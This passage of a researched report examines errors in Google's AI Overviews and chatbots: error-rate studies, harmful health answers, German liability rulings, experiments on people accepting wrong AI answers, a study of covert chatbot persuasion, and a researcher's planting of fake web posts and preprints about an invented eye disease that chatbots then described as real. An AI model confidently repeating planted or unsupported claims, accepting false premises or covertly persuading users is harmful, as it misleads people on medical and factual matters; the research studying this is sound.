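Differences in method may help explain the threefold gap. Oumi used unusually hard questions and compared each answer with the passage behind the link, while Xu and colleagues compared claims with the cited pages. An overview also has two sets of sources, links in the text and a separate panel. In the product searches that *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) examined, the panel held 7.2 pages on average and the text 5.8. An auditor who records only one set may miss the page that supports a claim. Webb concedes that the model may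 also draw on text that Google never shows, but readers can only check an answer against the sources they can see.

### Google's objections

Google spokesman Ned Adriance said the study "has serious holes". The company objects that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that Oumi used one AI to grade another, and that the questions are unlike what people search for.

If the benchmark's answer is wrong, a correct overview can be counted as an error. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their usual result on Google's corrected version of the benchmark. But the overall error rate is only nine percent, so in the worst case a third of the errors could come from mistakes in the benchmark.

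Using an AI grader is a minor problem for accuracy, since a model can easily compare a short answer with a known correct one.

Checking whether a passage supports a sentence is harder. Oumi's staff checked HallOumi by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found few mistakes, but the sample was small. Readers can therefore be more confident in the accuracy figures than in the grounding figures.

Google's point about realistic searches is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that a question got into SimpleQA only if at least one AI model had failed it, and that OpenAI designed the test for models without internet access. Everyday questions are probably easier on average. But every SimpleQA question has a single undisputed answer that doesn't change over time, and many questions about health or the news have no such answer. The error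 rate on some topics could therefore be higher than 9%.

In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026), Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the objection "somewhat valid" and added that outside researchers can only test the feature through the ordinary search page. Google could settle the matter with its own data. In 2024 it wrote that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a web page above the results, but it gave no rate for either. It has reported that Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time when working without search, and it maintains that overviews do better because they draw on search results. The Oumi figures also predate Gemini 3.5, which Google released in May 2026, and the newer models that followed, so the current error rate may well be lower.

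### From an error rate to errors per hour

The New York Times estimate starts from the more than five trillion searches Google handles each year. If 9% of them led to a wrong answer, there would be 450 billion errors a year, or about 51 million an hour.

This counts every search, including those that show no overview and those that aren't factual questions. The July 2026 estimates suggest that a little under half of searches show an overview. Many users are also looking for a shop, a login page or a video rather than a fact. There is no public figure for the share of searches that are factual questions, so the one-third in the table is an assumption.

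| Searches counted | Error rate | Errors per year | Errors per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 5 trillion | 9% | 450 billion | 51 million |
| The half that show an overview | 9% | 225 billion | 26 million |
| A third of that half | 9% | 75 billion | 8.6 million |
| A third of that half | 3% | 25 billion | 2.9 million |

The second row matches the figure of "up to 225 billion" false summaries a year in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026). The last row assumes that everyday questions are three times easier than SimpleQA's. The estimate falls by a factor of 18 from the top row to the bottom row, but it is still in the millions.

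All four rows count answers that Google's system generated, including those that users scroll past. It would take experiments to find out whether people who read a wrong overview believe it. An error about a museum's opening year also counts the same as an error about a dose of medicine. If one in a thousand of the errors in the third row changed what somebody did, that would affect 75 million actions a year, but nobody knows whether the true proportion is one in a hundred or one in a million.

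Oumi also did not test whether people would have got better answers from ordinary results, as The Decoder points out. If ordinary results would have left users with a wrong answer in 12% of the factual searches in the third row, overviews with a 9% error rate would prevent 25 billion errors a year. If ordinary results would have done so in only 6% of those searches, overviews would add 25 billion errors. Among the known cases, ordinary results did report Hogan's death, but someone who looked up the Marley museum on Wikipedia would have found two different years.

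### Health answers

An average error rate is a poor measure of the rare answers that could hurt someone. In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of overviews on medical questions. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Specialists said this reversed the standard advice and could raise a patient's risk of dying. Another overview listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The head of information at the mental health charity Mind, quoted in Search Engine Journal, said some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice".

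The Guardian showed answers to experts, whose judgments are good evidence that the text was wrong and potentially dangerous. Its findings can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the reporters were looking for bad answers. The published examples also don't identify a patient who followed a bad answer, so by the counterfactual standard the investigation documents a hazard rather than a demonstrated harm.

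Google removed the overviews for only two queries, both about the normal range of liver tests, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). The overviews had left out that normal values vary with factors such as age and sex. A spokesperson said the company doesn't comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context. Slightly reworded versions of the same queries could still bring up an overview, IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports. In 2024 Google had written that it already had strong guardrails for health and that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one, but from the outside, it appears to have done so here.

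### How many people open the links

Google tells users in small print to double-check AI Overviews and provides links for that purpose. In the Pew data, 88% of AI summaries cited three or more sources, but users clicked on a link inside the summary in only about 1% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

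The gap between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries stop people from clicking. Overviews appear more often for long questions, and people who ask those may already have different habits. Broader trends don't settle the question either. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026) reports that 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click, up from 60% in 2024, but that count includes searches with no overview. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), a marketing agency's study of 53 brands, found that a long decline in click rates had levelled off by early 2026.

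Even without a comparison group, the 1% figure means that hardly anyone now checks an overview by following its links. Whether an error stops at a later step therefore depends mostly on what readers already know or what else they happen to notice on the page.

### Careless speech

A wrong museum date that nobody checks is an example of what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call careless speech. They argue that language models produce answers that sound plausible, helpful and confident, but that some of these contain inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. Each mistake is too small to alarm anyone, so nobody corrects it. The mistakes accumulate over time, and because many people rely on a few similar systems, what people know also becomes more uniform. In their view, this harms science, education and the facts that a democracy shares, even though no single answer does noticeable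 damage.

AI Overviews fit the first half of this argument well. The errors are numerous on any reasonable estimate, most are minor, and few users check. The second half is a prediction about what people will know, and it lacks evidence. Correct answers accumulate too, and by Oumi's figures there are about ten for every wrong one. Errors also do less damage to shared knowledge if they are scattered. The same query can return a right answer and then a wrong one seconds later, so two people who search for the Marley museum may disagree and therefore have a reason to check.

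A test would need facts that overviews regularly get wrong and comparable facts that they get right. Researchers could ask people about both at intervals, comparing those who see overviews with similar people who don't. Google's staggered launch across countries may make this comparison possible. If Wachter and colleagues are right, people who see overviews should lose more knowledge of the facts that overviews get wrong than they gain of the facts that overviews get right, and their wrong answers should increasingly match those in the overviews. If they end up knowing as much as the other group or more overall, and their mistakes stay scattered, the argument fails for this product. The researchers would have to fix the period in advance, because anyone can defend a prediction of slow decline by asking for more time.

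Overviews could also cause harm more slowly, without any errors at first. Xu and colleagues found that well over half of the pages that overviews cite carry display advertising. The publishers of these pages lose income when readers don't click through. If some of them stop publishing, good pages would become scarcer and data voids more common, leaving overviews with worse material to summarise. This seems plausible but is so far only conjecture.

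### Who is responsible for a false overview

EU law has no general rule against stating falsehoods. Wachter and colleagues found only limited duties of truth in particular sectors, and proposed a new duty for language model providers. The two large digital laws approach the problem through systemic risk. The Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to assess and reduce risks in four areas: illegal content, fundamental rights, civic discourse and elections, and public well-being, including the protection of minors. Dangerous health answers could count as a risk to public well-being, but a wrong date probably falls under none of the four areas.

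The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this definition can miss large-scale hallucination, which is not specific to the most advanced models. AI Overviews illustrate their point, since the danger comes less from the model's power than from its place at the top of the world's main search page.

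Someone defamed by an overview can rely on ordinary national law, as two German publishers did in a case before a Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026). When a user typed one publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting overview stated that the company was known for dubious practices, described subscription traps and advised readers what to do. It had confused the publishers with other firms. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention either publisher.

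The publishers complained on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced similar text. On 28 May the court issued a temporary injunction covering most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Search engines are normally liable for other people's content only after someone has alerted them to an obvious violation. The judges held that this protection did not apply because the overview was Google's own statement. It contained an evaluation of the results in its own wording and structure, and it included claims that none of the linked pages made. Only Google could influence the system. The judges added that if Google were not liable, the publishers could have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages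 had never made the claims.

Google argued that users can check the links and know they should. The judges answered that a publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, and that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to verify them. The click data support the court on this point.

Four days later, a regional court in Berlin ruled in Google's favour in another case about overviews. A perfume maker had objected to answers that recommended cheaper "scent twins" of its products. *KI Flash* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SKW Schwarz, explains that the overviews largely matched the search results and linked each statement to a source. The court held that users would see them as search information, not as Google's own advertising. SKW Schwarz considers the two rulings compatible. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm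 Grünecker, says the two courts hold markedly different views of what a search engine is, and prefers the Berlin court's view.

The cases also involved different law, defamation of a company in one and trademarks in the other, so it is hard to show that the rulings directly conflict. The facts do suggest a distinction between them, since the Munich overview departed from its sources while the Berlin one mostly followed them. If later courts adopt that distinction, Google would be liable more readily for misstating its sources than for repeating a falsehood it found on the web.

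Grünecker expects the Munich court's statements about complaints to have the most important practical effect. Once someone objects to an overview, Google may have to compare the text with its sources, even if the violation isn't obvious. Removing one answer is not enough, because the system may generate a similar one at any time. Google has announced an appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

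Even if the ruling stands, it helps only people and companies that an overview names and harms. The publishers had a reputation to defend and could show the court a screenshot. Nobody has a comparable claim when an overview gets a museum's opening date wrong.

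## Experiments on what people do with wrong AI answers

Counting Google's wrong answers doesn't show how many people believe them. Two experiments, one with news headlines and one with logic puzzles, compared people who saw wrong AI answers with people who saw none. In both, the wrong answers made people less accurate. A third experiment, on medical symptoms, found that people often failed to use right answers.

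### ChatGPT's verdicts on headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true and half false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw ChatGPT's verdict under every headline, a third could click to see that verdict, and a fourth saw a fact-check written by a person.

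The experiment used verdicts that ChatGPT gave in early 2023, so it is now more informative about readers than about models. But the researchers used ChatGPT's real errors instead of planting their own. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones.

On average, ChatGPT's verdicts didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones. DeVerna and colleagues measured "discernment", the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower with ChatGPT's verdicts than with no verdicts, a difference that could easily be chance, and 18 points higher with human fact-checks. The human fact-checks were always right, while ChatGPT gave a definite and correct verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines, so the results don't mean that people trust humans more than machines.

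The averages also hide what happened when ChatGPT was wrong or unsure. The table compares people who had to see the verdicts with the control group:

| Headline and verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, called true | 3 | not significant | +11.1 points |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.8 points | not significant |
| True, unsure | 13 | not significant | not significant |
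| False, called false | 18 | not significant | not significant |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.1 points | +9.8 points |

When ChatGPT called a true headline false, roughly one reader in eight stopped believing it. The effect of "unsure" is harder to interpret. Belief rose for false headlines with that verdict but did not rise significantly for true ones. This suggests that readers weren't treating "unsure" as a sign that a headline was true, although a reader who noticed that 13 of the 15 "unsure" headlines were true could sensibly have done so. The increase also comes from only two headlines, and the breakdown by verdict was an exploratory analysis that DeVerna and colleagues added after the planned ones.

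When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict on a false headline, those who looked were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly called it false. The verdict probably didn't cause this. People may look up claims they already believe and then ignore the answer. In ordinary life people choose what to ask, so an experiment that makes everyone read the same answers can miss this effect.

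### Puzzles with answers made right or wrong at random

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026), of the Wharton School, controlled the AI's errors. Their participants solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

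Of the 359 people in the first study, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions, chosen at random for each puzzle, made the model give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants opened the chat on about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

The third study had 450 participants. Some could earn 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct solution and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. All 450 also did one puzzle without the assistant.

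| Correct solutions | No assistant | Assistant wrong | Assistant right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First study | 45.8% | 31.5% | 71.0% |
| Third study, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 68.5% |
| Third study, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 81.0% |

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. Across the three studies, participants who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed it 73% of the time. This figure measures only whether participants followed the assistant, so someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer.

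Participants who followed a wrong answer might have been wrong without it, since more than half of the unaided solutions were wrong. In the first study, wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles where the assistant was wrong. If the assistant made no difference to people who didn't open the chat, a wrong answer replaced a right one in about 27 of every 100 consultations (14.3 ÷ 0.528). Participants followed the wrong answer in 80 of every 100, so about two thirds of those who followed it would have been wrong anyway.

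The assistant was wrong about half the time but still helped on average. People who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people who worked alone. By the same arithmetic, people with an assistant that was right only 36% of the time would have done as well as people who worked alone. That threshold applies to trick puzzles, which people do badly on by themselves. On questions people usually get right by themselves, a wrong answer from an assistant can do more harm and a right one can help less.

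People with access to the assistant were also more confident in their solutions (77% versus 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Psychologists had described it in the 1990s. It can lead to errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong output, such as a bad correction from a spelling checker. It can also lead to errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as a misspelling the checker didn't underline.

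People who accept a wrong answer show automation bias only if they had contrary evidence within reach. Someone who knows nothing about a subject and accepts an answer from a system that is usually right is behaving reasonably, even when the system is wrong. In the puzzle experiment, the contrary evidence was the person's own reasoning, so the 27 in 100 are a closer measure of the bias than the 80. Most readers of a headline about an unfamiliar event have no such evidence, so their trust in ChatGPT's verdict may have been misplaced without being biased.

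People also sometimes rely on algorithms too little. Shaw and Nave cite earlier research on "algorithm aversion", in which people used an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. It therefore matters whether people follow a system more when it is right than when it is wrong. In the puzzle experiment they did, but by only 13 points.

### Medical answers that didn't reach the final decision

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two medical scenarios each, from a set of ten written by doctors. In one, a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from treating themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o,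 Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

Given the full scenario and working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they did so in about 69%. Participants who had used a model then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. All groups were about equally poor at choosing what action to take, and fewer than half of the participants chose correctly.

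The right answer therefore tended to get lost at two points. First, participants often left out information the model needed, as they did in the opening messages of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. Second, participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models proposed an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, hardly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

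Some of the models' answers were dangerous. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The study does not isolate the effect of wrong answers, because it did not assign them at random. It does show that people don't accept everything a chatbot tells them. Puzzle solvers followed nearly all the right answers, while the medical participants failed to use many of theirs. This may be because the puzzle assistant gave a single answer to a closed question, whereas users of the medical models had to choose among several possibilities.

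The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. A developer would need to test this with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to the human participants' scores.

### What makes people more or less likely to accept an answer

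In the puzzle studies, wrong AI answers reduced accuracy less among people who scored higher on a short intelligence test or who enjoy effortful thinking, and more among people who trusted AI more, though these are correlations. Knowledge of the subject probably protects people as well, but none of the three experiments varied it.

People who are confident in their own judgement may be less likely to ask an AI assistant or follow its answer. That would help only if they were confident when they were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used 30 two-choice questions on which people averaged 47% correct, slightly worse than guessing, while their average confidence was 64%. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so the gap will be smaller on easier ones.

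**Confident wording.** In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw attributes people's deference partly to the way AI "speaks with confidence" and "carries few markers of doubt". This is plausible, but his experiments didn't test it, because the assistant always sounded confident. One of Bean's participants justified a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The evidence on explanations is better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found in a controlled experiment that explanations made people rely more on an answer, even when it was wrong. Inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce this effect. If newer models make fewer errors but explain them more coherently, as the tests of reasoning models suggested, readers will see fewer inconsistencies to warn them that an answer is wrong.

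**Time pressure.** Shaw and Nave's second study gave 228 of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy fell, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. Hurried participants who opened the chat followed wrong advice about as often as the others who did (72% against 75%). The main difference was that hurried participants who rejected the advice were less likely to find the right solution themselves.

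With rewards and feedback, participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers they had consulted, up from 20%. But they also became much better at solving puzzles alone, and a wrong answer lowered their performance by 18.7 points from that higher baseline, compared with 11.7 points for participants without rewards. The baseline is one puzzle per person, so the increase may be noise, but there is no sign that wrong answers did less harm. The study also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which would have alerted people that the assistant made mistakes.

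The nearest evidence on warnings comes from a study of authorship labels. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, although most participants believed the label. Because these labels named an author and didn't warn of mistakes, we still don't know whether the small print under Google's AI Overviews makes anyone more careful.

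**Links.** *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways of showing people the evidence behind AI answers, with 54 participants for each. The three groups judged between 81% and 86% of the answers correctly, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. The researchers excluded participants who repeatedly failed to open the supporting material, so the result applies to people who look at the evidence. Hardly any readers of Google's AI summaries do.

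Some designers colour the parts of an answer in which a model has little confidence. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports that they expect this to lower readers' trust in those parts, which would be a sensible reaction. The two false headlines that became more believable when ChatGPT was "unsure" are a reason to test that expectation for each design. A vague "it is possible that" may sound like mild support.

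### When chatbots improve knowledge

These findings don't show that using a chatbot leaves people worse informed overall. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in the UK research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19). Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and others used a search engine. Before and after the research, everyone rated how much they agreed with true and false statements on all four topics.

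Looking things up made people believe true statements more and false ones less, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search. In the statistical model, the gain from research was 0.26 and the additional gain from using a chatbot was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective, but they clearly didn't cancel the benefit of research. Chatbot users also finished about two minutes sooner. A second trial with 1,711 people found no difference when GPT-4o had instructions to flatter the user's beliefs or argue for one side.

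This result is the strongest evidence against the simple claim that hallucinations make the public ignorant. It also fits the puzzle results, where people gained from an assistant that was wrong half the time. Both results depend on how often the system is right, and the four political topics are among the best documented. An average across many statements can also improve while the few false answers still mislead the people who receive them. Luettgau and colleagues didn't measure what those people came to believe.

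### Why persuasion experiments are a poor guide to errors

Much more research has tested how well chatbots can change people's minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. The researchers traced this advantage to the large amount of information the AI could deliver quickly. When it had to write at human speed and length, trained experts could match it. The finding therefore doesn't show that a wrong museum date, given without such supporting information, would be as convincing.

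The most realistic trial found a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters for everyday use. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered an opening. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Expressed as a vote for or against a payment of $1,500 a month, the shift was about one percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7, which includes no effect). A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 21 points.

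This is partly because people rarely encountered the argument. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the participants never saw it mentioned. Those who received the argument moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, still far less than the shift after the open conversation.

Wrong answers may have more effect than this covert persuasion did. A covert persuader has to wait for a chance to raise its subject, whereas a user who gets a wrong answer has just asked for one. The chatbot also argued against opinions people already held, but few people have a prior opinion about when a museum opened. When a question contains a false premise, the wrong answer may even agree with what the user thinks.

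Other differences suggest that persuasion experiments exaggerate the danger of ordinary errors. A persuader pushes everyone towards a chosen goal, while errors push people in different directions, so their effects on public opinion may cancel out. Errors also don't come with arguments chosen to persuade. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as well as they could lower it, but telling the models to be accurate made them much worse at promoting the theories. Later corrections also reversed the increase in belief, but an ordinary error may go uncorrected because nobody notices it.

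### Repeated use, real stakes and passing it on

The puzzle and medical experiments each lasted a single session. Over months, people might learn which questions a chatbot gets wrong, or they might get used to not checking. In the first four weeks of the trial by Velez and colleagues, before any persuasion began, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. If people trust a chatbot more as they become familiar with it, they could also accept more of its errors. People in the puzzle studies rejected more wrong answers when they learned after each puzzle whether they had been right, but users rarely get such feedback on everyday questions.

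The stakes were also low for participants. Shaw and Nave paid 20 cents for a correct solution, and Bean's participants received £2.25 to imagine being ill. Someone with a real headache may check an AI's answer more carefully, or may be too frightened to check it. Professionals don't always verify what they use, even though they have a duty to.

These experiments also provide little evidence about what happens after the first reader. DeVerna and colleagues asked people whether they would share a headline, and cite earlier work in which answers to such questions correlated with actual sharing. Costello and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts. The chatbot's arguments for conspiracy theories changed beliefs but had little effect on the posts. Its arguments against them improved the posts considerably. If the same is true of ordinary errors, people may keep many of the falsehoods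 they accept to themselves. But a journalist or police officer who accepts one may include it in a report as part of the job, even if they would never have posted it online.

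## A made-up eye disease that chatbots described as real

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye disease called bixonimania and planted false reports of it on the web. Within weeks, chatbots were describing the disease as real. By the end of the year, a paper by three dermatologists in a medical journal had done so too. Her reports were deliberately false, but the chatbots' answers were still AI errors, because nobody at Microsoft, Google or OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. The word hadn't existed before, so every use of it goes back to the experiment, which makes this error much easier to trace than a wrong date.

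### The blog posts and the preprints

Osmanovic Thunström teaches students of medicine and psychology, and had noticed that few of them knew where language models get their information. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, a podcast interview from May 2026, she explains that she wanted an example they could follow through the whole system. She was thinking mainly of how models are trained. Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has collected web pages since 2007, and she expected some kind of filter to remove obvious nonsense.

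The invented symptoms were mild. Sore eyes and pink eyelids were supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Osmanovic Thunström says her team talked to doctors, patients and others about how to do as little damage as possible. The disease's name should have made a doctor suspicious, since "mania" is a psychiatric term.

The team began with two posts on the blogging site Medium, the first dated 16 March 2024. It then released two preprints, which are papers put online before other scientists have reviewed them. Osmanovic Thunström also invented a university and a researcher to make the disease seem more credible. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes a program that recognises the disease in photographs with 92% accuracy, and estimates that the disease affects about 1 in 90,000 people. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised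 trial in which four weeks of blue light increased the pigmentation around people's eyes by 15%.

Both preprints contain jokes that show they are fake. Google Translate renders the lead author's name as "the Lying Loser". The funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery". The first preprint thanks a colleague at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise, and states alongside its main result that "this entire paper is made up". The second recruited "fifty made-up individuals".

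Other signs take some knowledge to spot. Both preprints define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. The second sorts participants into skin types such as Q and Z, but the scale has only six types, numbered I to VI.

However, neither abstract states outright that the disease is invented. A person who read only the abstract, or a program that fetched only that passage, would have found a fairly ordinary summary of a medical study.

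The preprint server didn't stop the papers either. According to its record, it received the first one, by the fictional Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day. The second went online two days after submission.

### What the chatbots answered, and when

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes several chatbot answers from April 2024 that Chris Stokel-Walker reported in Nature. Microsoft's Copilot wrote that "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini wrote that it "is a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light". ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Nature dates at least one of them to 13 April.

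| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post |
| 13 April 2024 | Earliest dated chatbot answer |
| 15 April 2024 | Team submits the first preprint |
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | A paper in the journal Cureus cites the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | Cureus retracts the paper |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature reports on the experiment |
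| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second preprint |

The team hadn't yet submitted the first of its two preprints on 13 April, so the answer can't have come from a fake scientific paper. It most likely came from the blog posts. Osmanovic Thunström says the models picked those up, which surprised her.

The chatbots may also have picked up the disease from the user's question. The team sometimes asked about bixonimania by name and sometimes described discoloured eyelids and blue light. Models often accept a false premise, so a chatbot asked about an unknown disease may call it "intriguing" and "relatively rare" without having found anything about it. Gemini's answer is better evidence of a source other than the question because it gives the invented cause, but only if the question didn't mention blue light. The strongest evidence comes from answers in which the user described symptoms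 and the chatbot supplied the name, because a model is unlikely to produce the word "bixonimania" by chance.

### Learned in training or fetched from the web

A chatbot can pick up a falsehood from the web in two ways. The false text may be in the model's training data. Or a search system may retrieve a page containing it when a user asks a question, and the model then bases its answer on that page.

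A falsehood learned in training usually takes months to appear, because developers first have to collect the text, train a model on it and release the model. Deleting the original page afterwards doesn't change the model, which may keep repeating the claim until a newer model replaces it. But models learn rare facts poorly, so they may be unable to repeat a claim that appears on only a few pages. Osmanovic Thunström herself thought she had mentioned the disease too few times for a model to learn it.

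A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a falsehood as soon as a search engine has indexed the page containing it, even if the model's training ended long before the page existed. One page may be enough. The error can also disappear quickly, once the owner removes the page or the search engine ranks a better one above it.

The answer of 13 April came four weeks after the first blog post. Developers would hardly have had time to train and release a model on the post, so the chatbot probably retrieved it from the web. This is especially likely for Copilot, which Microsoft had built into its search engine, Bing. Osmanovic Thunström had planned to show how training data travel, but the earliest result seems to show retrieval instead. In her interview, she mentions both training and retrieval without distinguishing them. The source of later answers is harder to determine. Scientific American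 and Smithsonian magazine both suggest that chatbots were still offering the diagnosis in 2025, when newer models could have learned it in training.

The team could have checked by asking the same model the same question with web search off. If the model still named the disease from its symptoms, it would have to have learned about the disease in training.

### Why nothing contradicted the blog posts

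Bixonimania is an extreme case of a data void. A search engine ranks pages against one another, so a bad page about a common disease normally ranks below hundreds of better ones. When the disease's name is newly invented, there are no better pages, and two blog posts can be the best results. Nothing on the web contradicts them, because doctors don't write about diseases they have never heard of.

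A careful person might take the disease's absence from textbooks and hospital websites as a warning, since a real eye disease would appear there too. A chatbot that summarises whatever its search returns will miss this warning unless its developers have trained it to consider what is absent from the results.

There is no data void for the symptoms, because many good pages discuss pink or sore eyelids. These pages affected the answers. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled these out and said that she spent a lot of time in front of a screen and was thinking of buying blue-light glasses. The chatbot then suggested other conditions, such as hyperpigmentation (darkened skin), and eventually bixonimania.

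So a patient with red eyes was unlikely to get the false diagnosis straight away. People who had already rejected the common explanations were at greater risk. They may also be more willing than most to accept an unfamiliar explanation, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Whether it helped to look like a medical paper

The preprints look professional at a glance. They have abstracts, methods sections, p-values and reference lists, and they call dark circles "periorbital hyperpigmentation". Osmanovic Thunström was surprised at how seriously the models took them, because she considers preprints academia's tabloids. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing website, reports a researcher's view that professional-looking medical text makes models hallucinate more.

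This is plausible. Most text in the form of a medical paper is meant seriously, so a model that has learned to continue such text will tend to continue it seriously too. But the experiment can't show how much the format mattered. The answer of 13 April shows that a chatbot could accept the disease without any paper. From 26 April, the blog posts and a preprint were both online and used the same word, so it is impossible to know which of them a later answer relied on unless the chatbot linked to its source. Even the figure of 1 in 90,000 wouldn't show which source the chatbot used, because the first blog post, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", may have contained it too.

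To measure the effect of format, researchers would have to present the same claim in different formats. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) does something similar with false medical claims that a user makes in conversation. In one version, the user disputes the model's answer without citing a source. In another, the user cites a study in a made-up journal, and in a third, made-up guidelines and the agreement of several experts.

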